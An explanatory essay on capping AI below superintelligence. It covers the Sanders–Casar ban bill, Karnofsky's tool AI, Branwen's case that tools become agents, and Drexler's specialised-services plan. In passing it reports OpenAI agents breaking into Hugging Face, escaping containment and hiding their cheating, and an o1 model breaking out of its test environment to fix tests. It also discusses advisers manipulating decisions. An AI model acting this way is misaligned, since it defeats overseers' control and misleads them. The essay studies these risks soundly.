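# A flourishing human future with powerful narrow AI and no superintelligence

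## What a world without superintelligence would allow and forgo

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators think humanity should develop artificial intelligence (AI) only up to some limit. They welcome AI that forecasts storms or helps chemists find drugs, but they want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

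Some advocates set such a limit by what a system can do, others by how freely it acts or how many kinds of work it can take on, and legislators have recently tried setting it by the amount of computing used in training. The level matters a good deal, because a limit that exempts nearly everything people now use could, if set slightly lower, cover products that millions of people already have on their phones.

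Critics of a ceiling on AI capability think the world would forgo the cures and wealth that the strongest systems could bring. Advocates answer that specialised systems can deliver a large part of these benefits, and that the rest is not worth the danger of machines nobody can control.

### The terms

People on both sides use the vocabulary loosely, so it helps to fix it first.

- Narrow AI is AI that its developers built and trained for one domain. In a memo for state lawmakers, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) lists speech recognition among its common uses.
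- A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and people can turn it to many tasks. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, can draft a contract and debug a program.
- Tool AI serves human users under their control and does not pursue goals on its own. An online translation service returns its translation and then does nothing until the next request.
- An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The notorious example is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they escaped containment during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating.
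- AGI (artificial general intelligence) matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive tasks. It has no agreed example, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as theoretical.
- Superintelligence has no existing example. What does exist is superhuman skill in particular fields.

Capability, generality and autonomy are the three properties behind these terms, and they can vary separately. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess superbly but had no use outside it. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy, since it works unattended for an hour at a time, but little capability. GPT-4 in a chat window covers a very wide range of subjects, though in most of them it falls below the level of a good specialist. It also stops after every answer until the user writes again.

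"Superhuman and narrow" is therefore a coherent description, and the hope of a rich future under a ceiling depends on it. If the properties come apart, people can push capability as far as it will go in protein chemistry while they hold generality and autonomy down. (Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, builds his own test for dangerous systems on the combination of all three.)

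It is unclear whether developers can easily separate high capability from generality and autonomy in the work that matters most. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, but a system meant to find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease may have to read papers, write code and plan experiments. A system that can do all of this has a fair amount of generality and probably some autonomy.

### Renouncing, delaying, redirecting

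People who say they are against superintelligence can want quite different things. One way to tell most of them apart is to ask whether researchers should build superintelligence if they proved next year that they could do it safely.

People who favour permanent renunciation still answer no. They may object that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give its owner unlimited power, or leave everybody else with nothing to decide. People who favour delay answer yes, and regard the years of waiting as a regrettable loss. A third group would move money, talent and public computing towards specialised tools without banning anything, so the question hardly applies to them.

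The same objection is much stronger against some of these positions than others. If superintelligence would cure cancer, renunciation gives up that route to a cure for good, and a delay postpones it by however long the safety work takes. Redirection may sacrifice nothing, but it also does nothing to stop a company that would rather carry on. A permanent ban is harder to sustain than a delay, because it has to survive every future government and every fall in the price of computing, rather than last only until the research is done.

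Supporters of the same measure often don't distinguish between these aims. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, supports the bill. He calls a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future" in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but that description fits a delay better than a permanent ban.

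### A yardstick for the benefits

Saying what a ceiling on AI capability would forgo requires a forecast of what lies above it that is specific enough to check. The most useful is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes what he thought could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI.

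Amodei's essay focuses on biology. His basic prediction, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces, is that AI would compress into 5 to 10 years the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to the essay, summarises the medical predictions as prevention and treatment for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei also thinks the human lifespan might double, to about 150 years.

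He expects cures for most mental health conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and some improvement in how well healthy people think and feel. He is less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year across the developing world, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within five to ten years, but he thinks it would depend on a deliberate effort to spread the benefits. He is even more cautious about governance. He thinks AI could strengthen democratic institutions and make public services fairer, but he sees no strong reason to think it inherently favours democracy.

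Amodei's company sells the technology, and he bases these hopes on general considerations about how science works, with no trial or data set to support the main estimate. They are not extreme by the standards of the field, however. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* reports his view that some of the changes could begin as early as 2026. But the five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives, so the absence of a cancer cure in 2026 is not evidence for or against his forecast.

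Amodei assumes AI well above the ceiling. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owners would run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. In the terms set out above, such a system is at least a highly autonomous AGI, and a population of them working together would be hard to distinguish from superintelligence. Amodei does not say in his forecast whether the cures actually need a system of that kind.

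### From a statement to a bill

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, welcome AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. But they call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they define as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

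Under the Statement, the ban cannot be lifted until certain conditions are met, but it does not have to be lifted once they are. People who never want superintelligence can therefore sign alongside people who want it in fifteen years. This helps explain why the coalition is so broad, but it also means we can infer little from the number of signatures about how many people want to give up superintelligence permanently.

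In March 2026, Sanders cited the Statement in the opening of his own bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). He introduced the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that Sanders introduced the act on September 3, but on that day he and Casar only announced the legislation, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls "forthcoming".

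The definition changed between the announcement and the introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, first proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so, which would include AGI. The sponsors' September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, so merely matching humans is no longer enough. This threshold is still much lower than the Statement's, which requires AI to outperform all humans at essentially everything. The release also doesn't specify which humans it means, and the gap between an average adult and the best specialist in each field is large.

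The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This half of the definition doesn't require broad capabilities, so in principle it could cover a fairly specialised system.

The sponsors would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). If courts read "deceive" broadly, the ban would already cover the agents that hid traces of their activity in the Hugging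 Face attack.

A temporary pause would accompany the permanent ban and apply to systems whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is 10²⁵ or more. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions would risk up to 20 years in prison.

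Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which was released in early 2023. The threshold is about half that, and products in everyday use already exceed it.

According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular use) a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Models already on the market, such as GPT-4, could apparently stay there but could not be changed. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune one of them to read its scans would have to wait, even though advocates of a ceiling say they want this sort of supervised, specialised use.

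Casar insists that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praises medical breakthroughs. The compute threshold leaves plenty of room for systems built for a single scientific purpose, since developers of protein-structure and weather models have generally used far less than 10²⁵ operations. But the amount of compute used to train a model is little guide to whether it is narrow, obedient or harmless. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using such thresholds as a first filter, complemented by tests of actual capabilities. The sponsors would let the head of the department adjust the threshold every year. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes this as total authority to define "advanced" AI, so the threshold would depend heavily on who held the post.

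The bill was still in committee in November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in the next Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for AI legislation there but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". British legislators also have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

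## Karnofsky's tool AI and the argument that tools become agents

The bill Sanders and Casar introduced would limit how capable an AI system may become. An older proposal sets no limit on capability and instead restricts what a system does with its conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explains why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

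The Institute hoped to work out goals that would make a superintelligence act well towards humanity. Karnofsky thought this was probably beyond anyone's ability. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He thought it would be much safer to build a system that only gives advice.

Karnofsky's example of tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

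Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving out the execution.

Such a tool can still be wrong, for instance by misreading the question. But its instructions don't reward it for getting the user to act, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. People could also inspect its reasoning and predictions before acting on them, and use it to test the goals they meant to give an agent later.

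Karnofsky had in mind a "tool-AGI" that could out-think people in most fields, so his tool was not narrow. He was restricting its autonomy but not its capability or generality. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit the most powerful version of this tool, since it makes no exception for systems that only talk.

Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote itself and became an agent along the way. He replied that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others thought a tool would have to gather its own data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and that people could relax their checks on particular kinds of data collection once these had proved reliable. Still others told him that somebody would build an agent anyway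 to get ahead of rivals. He thought this called for security measures against reckless developers, but he did not specify any.

### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied later that year. He conceded that an advice-only system might be the best choice, but argued that the idea sounds simple only when described in English, and that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

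Google Maps works on a road network with known distances, where standard search methods find good routes. A system that plans cures or economic policy has too many possible actions to score them all, so it has to search selectively. What it finds will depend on the search method as well as the goal. Yudkowsky counted four components that Karnofsky had left unexplained: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way of searching for plans, and a way of explaining the result.

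The explanation may be the hardest of these. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it based the recommendation on a search through billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planning system might offer a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists might be unable to confirm from the sequence even that the protein folds as predicted, so they would have the choice Karnofsky promised them but no basis for making it.

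Programmers could require the system to produce only plans that people understand, but then it would be optimising what people believe. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and a system built to make accurate predictions answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then takes his own life. The prediction was correct and the disease is gone at no cost, although the system only displayed text.

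The cancer example seems weaker than the patient example. Chemists can make the protein and test it in cells, animals and then volunteers, and doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Opacity is much more dangerous where people can't easily test the advice first, as with a plan to reorganise a banking system or respond to a military threat. The case for advice-only AI is therefore stronger in laboratory science than in government.

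In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong adds that when someone asks a tool for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The owner would still have to agree, so whether the tool becomes an agent depends largely on how tempting the plan is.

### Branwen's two arguments

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks owners will usually accept it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argues that agents are worth more to their users and learn better than tools.

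The economic argument starts from the delay that human approval causes. Suppose machines perform a fraction *p* of a process and become *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If a person's approval takes up half of the total time, faster machines can at most double the speed.

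For example, in a hypothetical laboratory, an AI system designs each experiment and a robot runs it, and the two steps together take an hour. Chemists working in shifts spend another hour approving each design. Later the machines become six times faster, but the chemists still need an hour for each approval.

| | Each experiment approved | No approval | Twenty approved at once |
|---|---|---|---|
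| Machines take 60 minutes | 12 a day | 24 a day | about 23 a day |
| Machines take 10 minutes | about 21 a day | 144 a day | about 111 a day |

Removing the chemists doubles the output at first and multiplies it by seven after the machines improve, so the pressure to remove them grows as the technology gets better. The last column assumes that the chemists can review a plan for twenty experiments in the same hour. Reviewing plans recovers most of the lost output, but the chemists give each experiment less attention and have less freedom to change course halfway through. Branwen's argument is therefore much stronger against approving every step than against approving plans.

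High-frequency trading firms buy and sell in fractions of a second, and Branwen says none could stay profitable with many humans in the process. When something goes wrong at that speed, people may be too slow to stop it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 after it installed faulty software.

A human overseer can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players choose their moves with a computer's help. Branwen recounts that people once added a good deal by picking among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 their mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He also thinks customers never wanted advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination and accepts a good route only as a substitute.

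The technical argument is that a system can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. For example, a system might be looking for the dose, between 0 and 1 gram, at which a compound becomes toxic. It needs roughly 1,000 results to locate the threshold to within a milligram if the doses are chosen at random, but only about ten if it picks the doses itself, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. In general, for simple problems like this, the number of examples needed falls from being proportional to 1/ε to being proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

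Branwen finds the same advantage at many levels. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves from a fixed collection of games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent with enough training should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions.

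Most of these "actions" are harmless, however. A network that concentrates on one part of a photograph affects nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, and the finished program could recommend moves to a human player as easily as it could play them. In the dose example, a chemist could approve all ten tests and lose some time but no information. Such approval is close to what Karnofsky suggested for data collection. The technical argument shows that trial and error helps AI systems learn, but not that developers must let the trained system act unsupervised.

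Branwen's side answers that habits acquired in training may persist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair faulty tests. Branwen added a note that GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents convincingly. If prediction alone can produce agent-like behaviour, leaving out the execution step may not be enough to make a tool. Some researchers have since looked for question-answering designs without goals.

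### From assistants to agents, 2025–2026

In 2023 most users of language models copied text out of a chat window and decided what to do with it, much as Karnofsky had imagined. Since then developers have sold more and more systems that edit files, run programs and send messages themselves.

These agents can take on much longer tasks than they could two years ago. METR, which tests AI systems, introduced a measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that human experts typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). By May the strongest models were reaching the limit of the test, and METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons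 of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long people let an agent work unsupervised.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some evidence on that from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Newer users let the agent act without their approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them had apparently stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble instead. In a broader sample of actions by customers' agents, 73%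 still seemed to have a human involved in some way.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on its main subscription plans, so that an automated check reviews each action and the user no longer has to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of requests, and teams that adopted the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and the teams that switched may have been more productive to begin with, but the figures are consistent with Branwen's economic argument. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

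The evidence is less clear outside programming. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who saw any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit also stayed the same, at 37%.

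Surveys of how much authority companies give their agents have produced very different results. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them start financial transactions. PYMNTS, which studied large American companies in November 2026, found that 89% used agentic AI but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. The surveys had different respondents and questions, and neither measured how much work agents do, so a company with a single agent that approves refunds might well count towards EY's 41%.

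The evidence supports the economic argument fairly well in programming but only partly elsewhere. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, so supervising each step is less valuable to them than to a hospital or a bank.

These figures are very weak evidence about the technical argument, since neither METR nor the surveys compared an agent with an equally well-funded tool. The history of language models is mixed evidence. The models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of training Branwen expected to fall behind. Developers then trained them by trial and error to get better at reasoning and programming, as he would have predicted.

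### Whether a law could change the economics

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. Regulators have resisted similar pressure before. Large passenger jets fly mostly on autopilot, yet aviation authorities require two pilots in the cockpit. An airline would save money by dropping one, but the rule also binds its competitors, so it doesn't lose business to them by keeping both.

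Companies already respond to rules about AI. In a survey of 1,667 senior executives that IBM and Oxford Economics conducted between April and June 2026, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). A legal duty to get human approval would make autonomy less profitable, as would liability for the damage agents cause.

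If people approve 97% of an agent's requests, a law requiring approval of every action could produce many clicks but little supervision. Lawmakers would probably do better to require a person's decision on whole plans and on irreversible steps, such as large payments or the synthesis of a dangerous compound. In the invented laboratory, once the machines have sped up, requiring approval of every experiment cuts output by about 85%, while approving twenty at a time cuts it by less than a quarter.

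## Drexler's plan for many specialised services instead of one general agent

Karnofsky and Branwen disagreed about whether a very capable AI system should act or only advise, but both mostly pictured a single system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that anyone needs to build such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a document or checking a bridge design. Together, these systems can do anything an AGI could.

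Drexler's plan is partly a forecast and partly advice. He calls it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop. The advice could still be sound if the forecast is wrong, but developers would then have to deliberately choose services over a general agent, and might have to give something up to do so.

### How the services multiply

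Drexler starts from the way people develop AI now, which is divided into many human tasks, such as designing networks, improving training methods, and working on tests or chips. If AI progress lets people automate human tasks one by one, it will gradually automate these tasks too. By 2019 software could already search for better network designs and tune training settings, although people still had to define what it searched through. Many older accounts of superintelligence instead describe one machine that rewrites its own program, becomes better at rewriting it, and soon far exceeds human abilities.

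Each automated task speeds up work on the next. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but no single system improves itself. One program might find a better training method and another might use it to train a translation model, which then does not change until its developers update it. When people want something done that no existing service can do, development services build and test a new one.

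Each service has a bounded task, with limited computing and time. Drexler's usual example is translation, which ends once the text is translated. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would have no use for money, extra computers or its own survival, which an agent with open-ended goals might well seek. He argues that stronger optimisation tightens the limits on each service, because a component that spends effort on anything outside its task, such as planning to take over the world, gets a worse score.

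This argument covers only waste that uses enough resources to affect the score. Drexler claims only that an optimised service won't do things that use substantial resources and are irrelevant to its objective. An unwanted behaviour that takes almost no computing could remain after optimisation.

Developers also have some control over services they don't understand. They can limit the information a service receives, wipe its memory after each job and monitor which other services it uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

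### Designing and building a hospital

Drexler sketches how services could handle engineering design in general. For an invented 300-bed hospital, the work might go like this.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | One service asks doctors, nurses and patients what they need | The health authority chooses the wards and sets the budget |
| Specification | Another turns the answers into floor areas, ventilation rates and other exact requirements | Managers settle conflicts, such as more single rooms against lower cost |
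| Design | Several services draft thousands of layouts in a fixed number of computing hours, and others simulate fires, infections and patient traffic | Nothing until the simulations finish |
| Review | Rival services look for faults in the best designs and estimate costs and risks | The authority picks one of three designs, and inspectors approve it |
| Construction | Services order materials, plan shifts and steer cranes | Site managers approve changes to the plan and can stop work |
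| Use | Services collect reports of faults from this hospital and others | Developers decide whether to update the design services |

Suppose no existing service can design the shielded room for a new type of scanner. The engineers would ask a development service to build one that can. The development service would combine existing components, train the resulting service and test its designs against rooms that already work. Once the engineers had approved the new service, it would be available for every later hospital.

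People decide at only a few points, as they would if they approved whole plans (see the previous section). Drexler leaves fast "tactical" actions to machines and slow strategic choices to people. For example, a crane has to stop at once if somebody walks under its load, but the authority can take a week to choose between three designs. He reasons that a system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so people would lose little by making the choice themselves.

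They would lose more if the adviser slanted the options. Suppose it recommends a ventilation system that would prevent 100 infections a year, and the authority has a 50% chance of accepting. If developers score the adviser on infections actually prevented, its expected score is 50. It could raise this to 90 by exaggerating the benefits until the chance of acceptance reached 90%. Drexler would instead score it on how many infections the system would prevent if the authority accepted. That score is 100 however likely acceptance is, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

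This removes one reason for an adviser to manipulate people, which was part of Yudkowsky's worry about advice-only systems. It doesn't help if the prediction is wrong, or if the specification leaves out something people care about. Drexler also expects commercial competition to favour advice customers like over advice that is good for them.

Drexler applies the same method to medicine. Nate Soares had warned in a draft paper that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler instead divides the work among separate services that model cells, develop techniques and compare research proposals, while people oversee the funding, the experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. The law already requires much of this oversight, so he counts it as part of the task rather than a delay.

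### How far this world fits under a ceiling

Drexler expects the services to become superintelligent at everything, including AI development. In his slides, he explains that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI. He objects to combining all these abilities in one autonomous agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

Whether Drexler's world complies with a ceiling therefore depends on what counts as one system. Each service could stay well within the limit in the Statement on Superintelligence, but the mature collection would clearly exceed it. Compute thresholds have the same problem. If developers trained 100 services with 10²⁴ operations each, they would use ten times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill without any service reaching it.

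Casar's stated target, recursive self-improvement, is a more serious obstacle because Drexler's services would design better AI systems with less and less human work. Drexler thinks basic research on algorithms needs very little supervision because its results don't directly affect the world. Most supporters of a ceiling would probably say that unsupervised AI research is what it should prevent.

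An early version of Drexler's world would fit a future without superintelligence much better. It could have excellent services for designing hospitals, finding drugs and running power grids, while people still did or closely directed the work of improving AI. But somebody would have to stop AI development at that stage, and Drexler gives no reason to stop. He also doesn't propose a ban on AGI agents. He thinks people will probably build them unless somebody prevents it, and he hopes that very capable AI security services will exist by then to contain them. Of the positions described at the start, his is closest to redirection.

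### Whether one agent would do better

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the plan with Drexler several times, shares his expectation that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weaker services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

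Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing his comments, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form such an impression and pass it to another that wrote the comments. Services could learn their own ways of exchanging information, but people might then be unable to understand the exchanges. Ngo points out that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts and connections people had designed. If any component that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is also a service, and dividing a system into services no longer makes it safe.

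He adds that people use mostly the same mental abilities for very different jobs. If hundreds of services need those abilities, it may be cheaper to build the abilities once, in a system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

Drexler answered some of this by arguing that separate components are easier to test and can carry knowledge from one setting to another. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a self-driving car trained only on roads may handle this badly, but it could use a component that learned about children in playgrounds. He also doubted that anyone would gain much by training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks, because learning transferred poorly even between similar games.

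Language models are evidence against that doubt. GPT-4 learned mainly from one broad body of text, yet people use it for very different jobs. Ngo was closer to the truth about shared abilities but less accurate about how they would arise, since he expected general intelligence to come from agents that interacted fairly freely with a real or simulated world. Broad knowledge does not turn a model into an agent with open-ended goals, and Drexler's ideal translator was itself meant to have broad knowledge.

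Ngo also worries that the people who are meant to choose could lose that role. Once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's strategy, shareholders have no reason to keep paying one, and they may tell the combined system to maximise the value of their shares. This is Branwen's commercial argument for agents, applied to the top of a company. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler predicts in his report that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. That seems reasonable for a president or a founder with a majority of the votes, but less so for a manager whom the board can dismiss.

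A coordinator also has to decide which service works next. For the whole hospital project, it would have to understand building, medicine and finance, and follow a plan for several years. Ngo suspects that such a coordinator would have the same broad knowledge and long-range planning that make a general agent dangerous. Developers could use a new coordinator for each stage and give it only the plan that people had approved. This would keep each run short, but each new coordinator would lack anything the last one had learned and not written down. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also want to split the coordinator into bounded services. If so, they mainly disagree about how much the split would reduce performance.

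### General models in specialised jobs

Four years after the report, Drexler wrote that its abstract model still fitted AI development quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had expected. "Orchestrating Intelligence", a June 2025 essay on his site *AI Prospects*, still presents specialisation as the way AI will develop, but its subtitle adds that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

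The collection can therefore include general-purpose models. In the hospital project, the same language model could interview the nurses, write the specification and criticise the designs, in separate sessions with different permissions. Drexler can accept general models fairly easily because he regards them as components and not as artificial people. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer's guide to his essays, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism one cornerstone of his thinking.

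Current general-purpose models make the plan easier to carry out, but they weaken the limits on what each service can do. A model that has only learned to draw floor plans can't write malicious software, but a general-purpose model given the same job may be able to. Only its training, instructions and permissions keep it to floor plans. Such a model is not narrow AI in the sense used here, even if its job is narrow. Reviews by rival services are also less valuable if all the rivals are copies of one model, because they are likely to miss the same faults. In 2019 Drexler called diversity essential to independent checks.

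Drexler's two essays from May 2025 are about international politics. In "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", Drexler favours security through cooperation because the results of a race would be so uncertain. Cooperation would also matter for a ceiling on AI capability, but the essay is about military competition.

### Whether the parts become a general system

Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. But he argues that a group of agents doesn't have to behave like one agent. For example, three services might rank hospital designs A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the group has no consistent goal to maximise. People can also ask competing services for advice, which they can't do with a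 single agent.

The vote proves only that a group can lack a common goal. If one coordinator settled every disagreement between the services, they could act as consistently as a company with a strong chief executive.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI may first emerge as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it, and credits Drexler with an earlier version of the idea. In the paper's example, an agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

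They expect companies to move in this direction because the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common protocols already help agents find and call on one another. A better coordinating program could then suddenly make the whole network much more capable, without anyone training a new model.

A patchwork could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues still count the network as AGI in a weaker sense. For example, an architect might take part in the process because the hospital's coordinator pays for a single drawing, but the architect doesn't control the process.

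The patchwork hypothesis rests on argument rather than experiment. Combining four skills to analyse a company's finances is far from matching people across most cognitive tasks, and the example doesn't show that the network would acquire goals of its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something as a group that their developers didn't intend, but they ran on general-purpose models, so the incident is weak evidence about what narrow systems would do together. A single agent might also become general before any patchwork does. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks of less than three hours, and the strongest have since gone far beyond that.

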